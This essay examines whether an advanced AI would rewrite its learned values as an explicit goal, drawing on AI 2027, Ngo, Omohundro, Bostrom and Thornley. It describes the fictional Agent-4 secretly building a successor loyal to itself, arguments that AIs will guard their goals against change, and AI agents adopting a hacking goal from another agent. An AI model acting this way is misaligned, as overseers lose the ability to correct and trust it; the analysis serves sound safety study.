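# Value systematization: whether an AI would rewrite its learned values as an explicit goal, and what the rewriting would change

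## The proposal and the premises it rests on

In value systematization, an agent, human or artificial, comes to treat the various things it cares about as cases of something simpler and broader. Writers on AI safety use the idea to ask what would happen to an advanced AI's values once it could examine and change itself. Developers train a neural network rather than writing a goal into it, and training leaves it with many tendencies that apply in different situations and sometimes conflict. Some writers expect a sufficiently capable AI to notice this, work out a statement of what it cares about, and use that statement to make its decisions, partly so that its values cannot shift later without its agreement. They base this expectation much more on argument than on observation.

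### Agent-4 and its successor

A concrete version of the idea appears in AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander published in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose models take over more and more of its AI research. By late 2027 in the story, 300,000 copies of a model called Agent-4 are doing that research at about 60 times human speed. A document called the Spec sets out the goals and rules OpenBrain wants its models to follow, but Agent-4 has not adopted them as its own. Its main assignment is to design its replacement, Agent-5, which it plans to make loyal to Agent-4.

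To do that, Agent-4 needs to know what it wants, but it has "a sprawling collection of conflicting heuristics" and no simple goal structure. Some of its preferences may be its real goals, while others may be urges it would disown on reflection or strategies that only served some other end. Agent-4 postpones most of the problem by building Agent-5 around one goal, to make the world safe for Agent-4. This means gathering resources and removing threats so that Agent-4 can go on growing in whatever ways it turns out to want. Later in the story, Agent-4 comes to understand its own circuits and rewrites much of the network as readable code. The new system, Agent-5, is somewhere between a neural network and an ordinary program.

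In AI 2027, Agent-4 does less to deliberately replace its learned values with an explicit goal than it seems to. A footnote distinguishes Agent-5's goal from Agent-4's. Agent-4's own values remain a tangle of drives and ideals, about which it still has a lot of philosophy to do. Agent-5's short goal refers to Agent-4 and leaves the content to be worked out later. Agent-4 puts off the replacement and still gets much of what it wanted. At the end of the story, in the 2030s, datacenters and laboratories cover the Earth, and bioengineered creatures resembling humans sit in offices approving of everything they see, because this satisfies some of the drives Agent-4 still has.

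This is a scenario, and nothing in it is evidence that a real AI would act like Agent-4. AI 2027 draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, but its five writers call their account of the models' psychology "best-guess speculation" and add that they are not particularly attached to this branch of events. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland defended the method, saying that vague claims are more likely to be true but that specific hypotheses are worth working through even when any particular one is unlikely. Agent-4's predicament is worth working through for the same reason.

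### How training produces many values and no stated goal

A language model begins as a predictor of text, and its earliest habits are closer to reflexes than to goals. In the example from AI 2027, the network completes "Pleased to meet" with "you". Developers then train the model to follow instructions and complete tasks, which strengthens whatever tendencies accompany success. A model that makes sure it has understood a task will complete more tasks, so training produces something like a drive to understand tasks clearly, even though nobody wrote that drive down. The company did write a Spec and can train the model on it, but has no sure way to check whether the model has adopted its contents.

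Training rewards behavior in the training situations, and different values can produce the same behavior there. In *AI Goals Forecast*, a companion to the scenario, Kokotajlo (2025) describes an experiment with a small network that learned to find cheese in virtual mazes. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the top right of the maze. When the experimenters put it elsewhere, the network went past the cheese and headed for the top right corner. It had learned, roughly, to go to the top right and then get the cheese. In training, that rule received exactly as much reward as "get the cheese" would have. Which rule a network learns depends on which is easier for it to learn, and Kokotajlo calls predicting this more an art than a science, if even that.

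The "if" in the maze rule matters. Kokotajlo distinguishes two ways an AI could have several goals. In a weighted compromise, it always cares about all of them and trades them off. In an if-else compromise, it pursues one goal in some circumstances and a different one otherwise. For example, a company might maximize profit but switch to disaster relief if a disaster struck in front of its own people and the victims were begging for help. If the company were trading off profit against relief, it would already be sending some of its profits to disasters elsewhere and would have a plan ready for a local one.

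Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland each estimated how likely these patterns were to feature prominently in Agent-3, the model before Agent-4. They gave the if-else pattern 80%, 90% and 80% respectively, and the weighted pattern 40%, 90% and 80%. They describe themselves as extremely uncertain. Still, although they wrote a story about an AI with one ruthless goal, they expected its predecessor's goals to depend on the situation. Kokotajlo also thinks an AI's goals might hold steady only within a normal range of circumstances. Outside that range the AI would try to extend them, and the result might depend on chance details of framing, much as a philosophy student's answer to a trolley problem may depend on which film the student saw the night before.

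*The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a short notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, summarizes a similar account of human beings proposed by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner. In their theory, a value is a "shard", an influence on decisions that reinforcement has formed and that certain contexts activate. For example, a friend's smile is rewarding, so the brain credits the thoughts that led to it, and the person acquires a "friendship-shard" that prompts them to spend time with the friend whenever the friend is nearby. If something like this picture is right for a trained AI, the learned values it might convert into an explicit goal are many tendencies, each active in some situations, with no master rule above them.

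### Terminal values, instrumental values and utility functions

A value is terminal if the agent holds it for its own sake, and instrumental if the agent holds it only as a means to something else. For most people, happiness is terminal and money is instrumental. The distinction is less clear in trained systems, and AI 2027 sketches how an instrumental value could become terminal. At first a model gathers information to be a more helpful assistant. The reasoning that links the information back to helpfulness uses computation and occasionally gets in the way, so training gradually removes it until the model gathers information for its own sake. An AI sorting through its values would then have to decide whether "gather information" is one of its goals or a leftover from training, a question Agent-4 postponed.

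Economists and decision theorists represent an agent's goals by a utility function *u*, a rule that gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. If an action *a* may lead to several outcomes *o*, each with probability P(*o* | *a*), then the action's expected utility is

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) · *u*(*o*)

where the sum runs over all the outcomes. An ideal agent takes the action with the highest expected utility. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, gives this as one of two main ways to define an agent; the alternative treats an agent as a predictor that acts to bring about a target distribution of events. The same work rejects the old reflex that software cannot have goals and that only its operator can. It points to an incident in July 2026 in which hundreds of AI agents took up the goal of hacking the site Hugging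 Face. The goal came from another AI agent and from no human.

A utility function can describe an agent without existing anywhere inside it. An AI that always balances goals A and B can be described by *u* = *w* · *u*_A + (1 − *w*) · *u*_B, where *w* is the weight on A. For an AI that pursues A under one condition and B otherwise, no such weighting works. A utility function can still fit this AI if each "outcome" includes the full history of what the AI saw and did, but that function only restates the AI's behavior. Kokotajlo observes that expected utility can represent pretty much any behavior, so it means little that some utility function fits an AI. To have an explicit goal, an AI must also contain a statement, formula or program, separate from the rest of its mind, that ranks outcomes or actions and that the AI consults when it decides.

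### Why an agent would protect its goals, and how they could drift

If an agent wants something to be true ten years from now, its future self will have to do much of the work of making it true. If that future self no longer wants it, the work will probably not get done, so the agent has a reason today to keep its goals from changing. Bostrom (2012) makes this argument in *The Superintelligent Will* for what he calls goal-content integrity, and Stephen Omohundro made a similar case four years earlier. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) lists the idea, along with "utility function preservation", in an overview of the accepted theory.

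The argument covers only terminal goals, since an intelligent agent will change its instrumental goals all the time as it learns. Bostrom thinks that for software, keeping its goals is in a sense more basic than survival, because a program that can copy itself need not care which copy survives as long as something with its goals does. Agent-4 fits this description, since its individual copies are indifferent to being shut down while the collective tries to preserve itself. In this wide sense, an agent preserves its goals by acting so that its future self, copies and successors all pursue its present goals.

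There are exceptions. An agent might change its goals so that others will trust it, because others have preferences about what it wants, or because it has a goal about what kind of agent to be. Bostrom's remaining exception is that an agent has a reason to discard part of its utility function if that part takes a lot of resources to store or process and is very unlikely to make a difference. This gives the agent a motive, based on its existing goals, to simplify them, but the motive seems weak for an AI with large amounts of memory.

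The usual reason writers give for an AI to rewrite its learned values as an explicit goal is that doing so would preserve its goals. This is awkward because the rewriting itself changes the AI's goals. An AI persuaded by this argument would rewrite its values only if it expected the explicit goal to preserve more of what it cares about than its learned values would if left alone, which depends on how fast those values would change.

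Goal drift is change in an agent's goals that its earlier self did not choose. In *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal imagine an AI that needs long-term memory to study new research topics for months. The memory changes how the AI behaves. Sometimes the AI decides to revise its values after thinking about moral philosophy, which is not drift. It has drifted if it notices that its attitude to democracy, for example, has changed and does not know why. Copies with the same weights but separate memories will also encounter different events and draw different lessons, and nothing in the weights forces them back into agreement. An AI that exists as hundreds of thousands of long-running copies could therefore end up with many versions of its original values.

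An AI's values could drift as it is modified, but there is not much sign of this yet. Clymer and colleagues tested the hypothesis that an AI that starts with the values its developers intended will generally lose them after enough modifications, and judged it probably false for current language-model agents. They point to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was not trained to be harmless or honest but whose written reasoning looks mostly benign. They also simulated 10,000 agents, with monitors removing some of those that had drifted. Drift slowed over time because the agents that changed fastest were removed first. When few of the starting agents were slow to drift, though, misalignment that the monitors could not see had more time to build up. Clymer and colleagues are concerned with AIs losing their developers' values, but an AI worried about losing its own would face the same process. If that process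 is slow or easy to correct, an AI has little reason to do anything as drastic as rewriting its values as an explicit goal.

### What training does to a model, and what a model does to itself

The term "value systematization" comes from the AI researcher Richard Ngo. *Value systematization* (Ngo, 2023) defines it as the process by which an agent learns to represent its old values as examples or special cases of new values that are simpler and broader in scope. The process involves a tradeoff between simplicity, which favors fewer and broader values, and what Ngo calls conservatism, which favors keeping the agent's existing values and goals. For example, an AI that is curious, likes getting access to tools and stockpiles resources might come to see all three as forms of gaining power over the world. This would simplify its values but depart considerably from curiosity. Ngo considers systematization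 the most plausible way for an AI to acquire broad goals that give it a reason to seize power, but acknowledges that the idea is very speculative.

Ngo describes most of this as something that gradient descent could do to a model. Gradient descent trains a network by changing its weights in many small steps, each slightly reducing error, and it is known to tend toward simple solutions. It might systematize a model's values without the model ever having thought about them. Ngo also considers a model that takes part. The model might reason about how to trade off its goals in a new situation, and training might then absorb that reasoning into the weights. Or it might explicitly ask which new values would best systematize its current ones, and intend its answer to end up in its weights.

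Conversion is deliberate, unlike simplification through training, and the difference affects what counts as evidence. If training favors simplicity, that is a reason to expect trained networks to have simpler values, regardless of what the networks would have preferred. It does not show that a model would choose simpler values, because the model would have to base that choice on its present values, and most of those may weigh against the change.

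### The five premises

A five-step argument concludes that we should expect an advanced AI to rewrite its learned values as an explicit goal, and to end up with values that are both its own and secure.

1. The AI's values are messy. They consist of many learned tendencies that depend on the situation and sometimes conflict. If training had already produced one simple goal, a possibility that Kokotajlo leaves open, there would be nothing to convert.

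2. The AI has reason to make its values explicit. Messiness alone does not supply the reason. In the discussion below Ngo's post, one commenter asks why an agent that values X, Y and Z would ever rewrite itself to care about W. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and treats a plurality of values as part of what keeps an intelligent agent adaptive in an unpredictable world. On that view a superintelligence would have no more use for a single utility function than people do.

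3. The AI can do it. It would have to find its values among billions or trillions of weights and state them correctly. Gatlen, in *AI 2027 Response*, doubts this, on the grounds that a model's values are fused with its whole architecture. By Gatlen's intuitive estimate there is a 90% chance that even Agent-5 would need more than a year to extract and transplant its values with better than 99% accuracy, "whatever that might mean".

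4. The result is still the AI's values, by the AI's own standards. A goal can fit everything an AI has done so far and still recommend things that the AI would reject. Several different goals may fit equally well, a condition known as underdetermination, and the AI must then choose among them with the same conflicting tendencies that it wanted to replace.

5. The result is easier to protect. A written goal must be easier to keep fixed, across copies and successors and over long periods, than the network it came from. Otherwise the AI has taken on the risks of conversion and is no safer from drift.

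These premises depend on one another, so it would be a mistake to estimate five separate probabilities and multiply them. For instance, much of the AI's reason for converting is the protection it hopes to gain. Whether an AI attempts a conversion depends on what it believes about its own abilities, the faithfulness of the result and the security of a written goal, but the outcome depends on the facts. An overconfident AI could convert itself and lose most of what it cared about, and a cautious one could decline a conversion that would have worked. Gatlen expects Agent-4 to be cautious and to stall work on its successor until it can be sure of the successor's values.

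### Explicit does not mean simple

The proposal tends to conflate explicit goals with simple ones. A goal is explicit if it exists as a separate statement that the AI consults, and simple if it is short and covers many cases without exceptions. A goal can have either property without the other. The maze network's rule was simple but was not written down anywhere, and a tax code is explicit but long and full of exceptions.

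AI 2027 shows how easily the two can be confused. It compares Agent-4's rewriting of itself to a programmer reducing tangled code to a few elegant lines, but the next sentence describes the resulting code as "very long and arcane". Agent-5's goal is a short phrase only because it refers to Agent-4 and leaves the rest to be filled in by Agent-4's unresolved values.

People who try to write down values for machines usually find that the description gets longer as they work. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) compares systems that learn values implicitly, from correlations in data, with systems whose designers state values as logical rules or utility functions. Because values depend on context, the rules need an exhaustive set of conditions, and a utility function must account for all kinds of exceptions and combinations. An AI stating its own learned values would have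 the same problem, and a faithful statement would be long if most of those values have an if-else form.

Explicitness and simplicity also have different effects. An AI can copy its goal exactly, or check that a successor has the same one, only if the goal is explicit. The goal need not be simple, since a long file is as easy to copy as a short one. The alarming forecasts, in which curiosity and a liking for tools become a drive for power over the world, depend on simplicity, because in them a broader value absorbs the old ones. An AI concerned only about drift could write out its learned values in full, exceptions included, and so have an explicit goal without having systematized anything.

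## Systematizing a value, and five processes that resemble it

Systematizing a set of values changes them, unlike writing them out in full. *People Can Start Investigating AI Value Reflection and Systematization*, a proposal to study the process in language models, gives the example of an agent that starts with "don't steal" and "don't cheat on your spouse" and might end up with "don't harm other people". The new value covers both of the old ones and many situations that neither addressed, but the agent would no longer object to a theft that harmed nobody.

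### The comparison with science

Ngo explains the process in *Value systematization* by comparing it with how scientific beliefs change. Physicists came to see Newtonian mechanics as a special case of general relativity, and biologists came to see most animal behavior as examples of traits that help animals reproduce. Each time, people replaced separate beliefs with a simpler theory that covered more. For neural networks, the closest example Ngo could point to in 2023 was grokking, in which a network that has stopped improving on its training data keeps training and then gets much better at new cases. Ngo's shortest summary of value systematization is "grokking values". Researchers usually attribute grokking to gradient descent's tendency toward simple solutions.

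One commenter doubted that anyone would call general relativity simpler than Newton's theory. Ngo replied that the fair comparison is with Newton's theory plus the ad hoc adjustments it needed for Mercury's orbit, but agreed that the relevant sense of "simpler" is hard to define. Simplicity here may be closer to being able to derive everything from a few premises. A value that is simple in this sense could still take a lot of work to apply, since an agent with one broad value may need complicated strategies to pursue it.

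A new theory can also change the concepts it explains. Before Darwin, people had a vague notion, mixed up with theology, that organisms were well fitted to their surroundings. Evolutionary theory changed what "fitness" meant. Ngo expects systematizing values to change them in the same way. A person with a rule against lying may have no settled view of what counts as a lie until some broader value supplies one, and this may slightly change the rule.

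The comparison is weaker when it comes to checking the result. Physicists can test relativity against Mercury's orbit, which does not depend on what they believe. An agent can test its new values only against the old ones it is revising. *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, a philosophical paper about language models, gives a further reason for caution: truths about what to value may not form a consistent whole the way we expect truths about the physical world to. If they don't, an agent that finds a single principle behind all its values may have invented it.

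### How honesty becomes a means

Ngo's clearest human example is utilitarianism, the view that we should do whatever produces the most welfare. Utilitarians typically start with moral intuitions similar to other people's. They then come to care mainly about maximizing welfare and to see many of their earlier intuitions as rough guides to it. Like relativity, utilitarianism gives clear answers in cases where the old ideas gave none.

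Suppose one of these people used to value honesty for its own sake. As a utilitarian, they value it because lies usually make people worse off, and they start lying whenever a lie would do more good. They behave as before on most days, since utilitarians mostly follow rules of thumb they worked out earlier instead of calculating the effects of every remark. Honesty is still one of their goals, but it is now a means rather than an end. Ngo thinks systematization might likewise preserve most of an AI's goals while changing which of them are terminal. Someone who watched only the AI's everyday behavior could easily miss this change.

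A commenter objected that utilitarianism is only an "attempted" systematization, because it gives up far too much for the sake of simplicity. The commenter compared utilitarianism to the theory that the world is an infinitely large jumble of random stuff. That theory is simpler than our best physics, but it implies that we are accidents and should expect to dissolve into chaos at any moment. Ngo had already granted part of this, writing that utilitarians must "bite many bullets" and that utilitarianism mostly attracts people who care far more about simplicity than about conservatism.

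The objection also raises a difficulty for Ngo's definition. If the old values are special cases of the new one, the new value should match them in ordinary situations, as relativity matches Newtonian mechanics at low speeds. But utilitarianism permits some ordinary lies that an honest person would refuse to tell. Some of Ngo's milder examples fit the definition better, because the person doesn't have to give up much of what they cared about before. Someone who cares about the people around them may come to care about a far wider circle, and someone who dislikes many particular ways humans harm nature may become an environmentalist.

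Most people do not systematize their morals as far as the utilitarian does, and many seem to feel no urge to. Another commenter quoted the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who read people stories about disgusting acts that harmed nobody. Students at the University of Pennsylvania were as likely as anyone to say that witnessing such acts would bother them, but they were the only one of twelve groups in which a majority, 73 percent, tolerated the act in the most notorious story. A few blocks away, some working-class adults were baffled that anyone would ask them why it was wrong. Systematizing looks more like a habit some people learn than a general consequence of intelligence. Ngo also warns against generalizing from human morality. People rarely try to systematize their taste in food, and AIs may systematize their values much less than humans do.

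### Five other processes

Concretization is the reverse of systematization: it replaces a broad value with a narrower one. In Ngo's example, an AI has learned to value acquiring resources, and its developers then train it further in environments where money is the only resource. Valuing money now earns as much reward as valuing resources. If valuing money is also simpler for the network to represent, the broad value may disappear, and the AI will then care about land or energy only as a way to get money. The two processes can work together. If an AI has merged all but one of its values into a single broad value, the remaining one adds disproportionate complexity, and discarding it would simplify the AI's values overall.

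Translation restates a value at a higher level of description. The idea comes from Thane Ruthenis, the commenter who doubted that an agent would have any reason to swap its values for a simpler one. Suppose an agent cares about two people, Alice and Bob, and has begun to make plans on the scale of whole countries. It cannot track Alice and Bob through every plan, so it works out how well they are likely to do in each state of the world economy. If *h* is a high-level state, such as a boom, and *l* is a detailed state that may go with it, the value of *h* is

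*u*′(*h*) = Σ P(*l* | *h*) · *u*(*l*)

where the sum runs over all the detailed states. Say the agent gives a detailed state 1 if Alice and Bob both do well and 0 otherwise. If they have an 80% chance of doing well in a boom and a 50% chance in a recession, a boom is worth 0.8 and a recession 0.5, so the agent works for a boom. It may look as though it has come to care about everyone's prosperity. But if it learned that this particular boom would ruin Alice and Bob, it would start hoping for a recession.

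Ruthenis thinks translation accounts for most of what Ngo calls systematization. High-level descriptions have fewer variables, so several values often turn into one, as when "I like Bob and Alice" becomes "I like people". An ideal agent would remember that "I like people" was only a convenient stand-in for the original values. Humans forget this, which Ruthenis thinks is how a person can drift from moral rules to utilitarianism. Ngo agrees that this happens, but thinks people more often change their values because the old ones were poorly defined.

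Discovery is learning what one valued all along. For example, a doctor who believes she wants to run a hospital might be offered the job, realize that she would never see another patient, and find that she cared about patients instead. She has changed her opinion of her values without changing the values themselves. Ruthenis points out that discovery is possible only for an agent that cannot inspect its values directly and has to guess at them. A trained network that cannot read its own weights is such an agent.

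In an ontological shift, the agent's concepts change, and a value stated in the old concepts may lose its meaning. For example, someone might want above all to do what God wants, then stop believing in God. Under their new beliefs, the old value no longer refers to anything, but those beliefs do not determine what should replace it.

Pruning deletes a value that never affects a decision. Ruthenis imagines a psychopath who loves money and power and would also get a slight thrill from killing someone in public. Killing would always lose him more money and power than the thrill is worth, so he trains himself out of the urge. In general, if an agent maximizes *u*₁ + *u*₂ + *u*₃, and *u*₂ always conflicts with the other two and is always outweighed, then maximizing *u*₁ + *u*₃ leads to the same choices with less computation. If *u*₂ occasionally outweighs them, the agent can keep a version of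 it that applies only on those occasions. Pruning resembles Bostrom's exception for parts of a utility function that hardly ever matter, but pruning in the strict sense changes no choices. To be sure of this, the agent would have to know every situation it will face. An AI that pruned a value because it never affected a decision in training might later face a situation in which that value would have changed its choice.

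### The gear and the piston

Ngo and Ruthenis tested some of these distinctions with a thought experiment about a machine. An agent wants one particular gear in the machine to keep turning at one rotation per minute. It then studies the rest of the machine and learns that the gear drives a piston and that a copy of the gear would drive it just as well. What the agent wants next depends on which process takes place.

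| Process | What happens to the agent | Do its terminal values change? |
|---|---|---|
| Systematization | It comes to value whichever gear drives the piston, and accepts a replacement | Yes |
| Concretization | It used to value the turning of gears in general, and now values only this one | Yes |
| Translation | It watches the piston as a convenient sign that its gear is turning, and would object to a replacement | No |
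| Discovery | It realizes that it always cared about whichever gear drives the piston | No |
| Ontological shift | It learns from relativity that "one rotation per minute" depends on the observer, and has to decide what it meant | Possibly, depending on how it restates the value |
| Pruning | It stops caring how shiny the gear is, which never affected what it did | Only by losing a value that never decided anything |

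Ruthenis argued that learning about the piston gives the agent no reason to change what it values, provided it already understood the gear correctly and has no conflicting value. Ngo suggested several ways the value might change anyway. For instance, as the gear wears down, the agent might revise its view of what counts as the same gear. Ruthenis counted this as an ontological shift, which the example was supposed to exclude. Ngo also suggested that the agent might have cared about whichever gear drives the piston and been wrong about which gear that was. Ruthenis considered this a mistake of fact that leaves the value unchanged, just as someone sending money to a friend can correct a wrong account number without feeling any differently about the friend.

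Ngo then offered a version with no mistake in it. The agent used to value this gear, and now it values the gear that moves the piston and does not mind a swap. Ngo considers this systematization because the agent has stopped caring about a physical property and started caring about a functional one. The agent might make this change because the functional property is simpler. If the gear repairs itself by constantly replacing its atoms, no clear line separates it from another gear, but "the gear that moves the piston" may still be easy to define. Ruthenis considers the same case discovery. On this view, the agent was only guessing at its own value and had put most of its confidence in "this particular gear". When the possibility of a swap came up, most of that confidence moved to "whichever gear moves the piston".

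The agent's past behavior cannot show who is right, because both values lead to the same actions until someone swaps the gear. Asking the agent beforehand would not help much either, since the question might itself produce the answer. Ruthenis and Ngo disagree about whether the agent's value already covered replacement gears. Ruthenis assumes that it did and that the agent was unsure how. Ngo thinks that values often don't cover situations their owner has never considered, so there may be nothing for the agent to discover. Ngo's assumption seems more plausible for a network that acquired its values in a limited range of training situations, at least for situations very unlike training.

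An agent trying to preserve its goals has no reason to resist discovering what it already values, but it does have a reason to resist systematization, which would replace something it cares about. An AI that confused the two could welcome a change that it would otherwise have tried to prevent. It would lose its original value and believe that the new one was what it had wanted all along.

### Explicit and implicit systematization

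The utilitarian reaches a new value by argument, but a mind can also settle conflicts between its values without putting anything into words. One commenter on *Value systematization* described a deontologist, a person who judges actions by moral rules, who finds that two of their rules conflict. The deontologist could reason out a general procedure for such cases, or could go with whichever rule feels stronger and let that decision become part of how they understand both rules. The second approach gradually builds up special cases in which one rule beats another. The commenter compared this to chess, where a player's principles become finer, less conscious and more full of exceptions as the player improves. Implicit adjustment can therefore resolve conflicts while making the values more complicated, which would not be systematization by Ngo's definition.

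Jan Kulveit, another commenter, thinks the human mind makes adjustments of this unspoken kind all the time and that people have no special process of systematization or concretization. In Kulveit's account, the brain runs models at many levels of abstraction, and each level adjusts to balance its prediction errors against those of the more concrete and more abstract levels around it. For example, a sensation of cold and a fixed expectation about body temperature lead to a general goal of staying warm, which leads to goals about clothing. Kulveit thinks the interesting problem is how this hierarchy stays mostly stable.

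Ngo calls this low-level systematization and distinguishes it from a high-level kind that seems to need abstract reasoning. Some people systematize their values far more than others who are just as intelligent, which a process that runs constantly in everyone does not explain. Kulveit replied that the high-level kind is often just the low-level kind applied to language. To Kulveit, a famous line about inalienable rights sounds more like words found to fit what people already felt than like the result of long abstract reasoning. Kulveit also suspects that in many self-described hardcore utilitarians, a somewhat confused verbal part of the mind is fighting the other parts and sometimes suppressing them.

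If that is right, stating a value is not enough to make it one's own. A commenter who agreed with Kulveit compared a written statement of one's values to a map. On this view, writing the statement doesn't change the values, and a person who acts on the statement against their values will probably feel bad. But a reply to *People Can Start Investigating AI Value Reflection and Systematization* describes how such a statement could change the values. Its writer feels bad when other people and some animals suffer, and sums this up as "I don't like it when other beings feel bad". After repeating the sentence often enough, the writer might start to feel bad about injured shrimp, which never upset them before. The writer finds it plausible that language models form values in the same way, but had not thought of an experiment to test it. If models do form values this way, an AI that wrote down its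 values only to understand them could change them without deciding to.

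## Reasons an AI might have to make its values explicit

If writing down its values could change them, an AI would want a good reason to do so, and messy values alone are not enough.

### Omohundro's argument from self-improvement

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro made the classic case that an AI would have a reason. *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) argues that self-improving systems will clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions unless something specifically counteracts this. Omohundro's talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), gives the reasoning, which goes roughly like this:

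1. An intelligent system takes the actions that it expects to achieve its goals, whatever the goals are and however its designers built it.
2. Once it is powerful enough, it can change its own software and hardware. A better algorithm will help with everything it does from then on, so it has a strong reason to improve itself.
3. Mistakes last just as long. If a change subtly altered the system's goals, the system would act badly, by its present standards, for the rest of its existence. It will therefore want to understand itself in detail before changing anything.
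4. Its goals may be buried somewhere in a complicated algorithm. Future versions will modify themselves too, and if those changes are to serve its present goals, it had better make clear what they are.
5. Goals compete. A robot that values both chess and checkers has to decide which to play, and a utility function tells it how to weigh them.
6. A system whose choices do not fit any utility function can lose resources and get nothing for them, so it will remove its inconsistencies where this is not too expensive.
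7. All its future behavior now depends on the utility function, so it will store the function explicitly and guard it.

Omohundro illustrates the danger with an agent that loves books. If a random error or an arsonist gave it the goal of burning books, it would start destroying what it used to protect. In an October talk, Omohundro (2007) added that systems with different starting designs, such as neural networks, evolutionary algorithms and theorem provers, would all become much the same kind of rational agent, because self-improvement would remove whatever was irrational in each.

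The argument works best for Omohundro's main example, a chess-playing robot. The robot already has a definite goal, so it only has to find that goal and write it down. A network whose tendencies depend on the situation may have no definite goal to find. To "clarify" its goals, it would have to settle questions that its values leave open, which would change those values. By Omohundro's own reasoning, an AI should be very wary of such a change.

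It is also unclear whether future versions would need a written statement of the AI's values. An AI can make many improvements, such as getting faster hardware or better tools, without changing whatever part of it holds its values, and it could keep a copy of its whole mind to compare with later versions. Omohundro also relies on a theorem from economics which, he says, shows that an agent must behave *as if* it maximizes expected utility or be open to exploitation. Even if that were right, an agent could behave this way without containing a utility function.

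### The money pump

Many later writers rely on the claim about exploitation. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 1 unit of money to swap an item for one it prefers. It starts with A, and a trader offers it three swaps.

| Swap | The agent gives up | The agent gets | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | C | 1 |
| Second | C | B | 2 |
| Third | B | A | 3 |

In each trade, the agent preferred what it got to what it gave up. Yet it now has A again and is 3 units poorer, and the trader can start over. Philosophers call this a money pump. In Omohundro's version, which has no trader, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, wasting time and fuel.

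Omohundro thinks competition pushes agents to correct preferences that rivals can exploit. But competition and natural selection only push agents to fix weaknesses that somebody is already exploiting. An AI examining its own design could look for every weakness that anyone might ever exploit, and would have a reason to remove them all in advance. On this view, the AI would become an expected-utility maximizer.

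### Why avoiding exploitation does not require a utility function

Writers on AI safety often say that "coherence theorems" prove this last step. Elliott Thornley went through the theorems they cite and concluded, in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), that none of them does. The main one, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, says that we can represent an agent as maximizing expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four conditions. The conditions apply to lotteries, which give various outcomes with known probabilities:

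- **Completeness:** for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one to the other or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- **Independence:** if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance *p* of X to the same chance of Y when both come with the same alternative Z.
- **Continuity:** if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and another is worse.

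Exploitation does not appear in the theorem, so we need a separate argument that an agent violating any of these conditions can be exploited. The A, B, C example supports only part of this, since it shows what is wrong with circular preferences. An agent can avoid circular preferences and still violate completeness, which Thornley thinks Omohundro overlooked.

An agent violates completeness if there are two options that it cannot rank but is not indifferent between. In Thornley's example, someone might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album, and might still have none if a dollar were added to the egg. If they were indifferent, the extra dollar would make them prefer the egg, just as it would make them prefer one of two otherwise identical piles of cash. Thornley calls this lack of preference without indifference a preferential gap. An AI with many separate learned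 values seems likely to have such gaps, since its training may not have required it to compare every value with every other.

A trader can try to exploit the gap. The agent has the egg and swaps it for the album, which it does not consider worse. It then swaps the album for the egg minus a dollar, which it does not consider worse either. It has now lost a dollar for nothing. But its preferences did not force it to make either swap. It can avoid the loss by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. The agent remembers that it passed up the egg, so it refuses the egg minus a dollar and keeps the album.

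Thornley shows that this rule never makes the agent act against its preferences, as long as its preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can plan ahead. Suppose the agent gave up X, and the rule now forbids Y because Y is worse than X, leaving only Z. The rule would make the agent act against its preferences if it preferred Y to Z. But then X would be better than both, and an agent that planned ahead would have kept X.

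This reply convincingly shows that an AI can have incomplete preferences, and so no utility function, without being open to this kind of exploitation. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) gives money-pump arguments for all four conditions, but as Thornley points out, those for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness. Gustafsson is also arguing about what rationality requires, not about what an advanced AI will do.

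The rule requires memory, which may be a problem for an AI that runs as many copies. One copy might give up the egg for the album, and another, unaware of that trade, might then accept the egg minus a dollar. To prevent this, the copies would need to share either a ranking or a record of what they had turned down. The record would be enough, and it would be much shorter than a statement of everything the AI values.

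### Coherence has a price

Money pumps also don't show which consistent preferences an agent should adopt. In *Why should ethical anti-realists do ethics?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers this problem for people. He asks why someone who doesn't believe in objective moral truths should look for general principles behind their moral intuitions, when they could just do whatever seems right in each case. The question applies equally to an AI that regards its values as its own and not as guesses about an external truth.

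One of two common reasons Carlsmith discusses for making values explicit is that the agent just wants them to be consistent and systematic. But this wish is only one of the things it cares about. If it has to give up something it loves to get a simpler set of values, it is hard to see why the agent should choose simplicity. Carlsmith makes an exception for outright contradictions, because nobody can both buy a suit and not buy it, whether or not they care about consistency.

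Another possible reason is the money pump, in which an agent with circular preferences is led to pay for a series of trades that leaves it where it started. Carlsmith used to like this argument but now finds it much weaker. An agent that notices a circle coming can pick one option and stick with it. Even if it sometimes loses a little money, it might gain more by practicing public speaking than by repairing its preferences. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A would also have to give up one of these preferences to escape the circle, and it may care about each of them more than about the money. Telling it that coherence would get it more of what it wants does not help, because the question is what it should want.

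In a follow-up essay, Carlsmith gives a reason that seems more relevant to an AI. An agent that never looks for patterns in its choices cannot see what it is doing overall, and might even be wrong about what kind of agent it is. Carlsmith's example is a man who says he treats all men equally and helps to found a country on this principle, while owning slaves. Once he has stated the principle, someone can compare it with what he does. An AI could likewise write a description of its values, check it against its behavior, and discover that it was a different sort of agent than it had thought. But this requires an accurate description, and an accurate description of messy values would not be simple.

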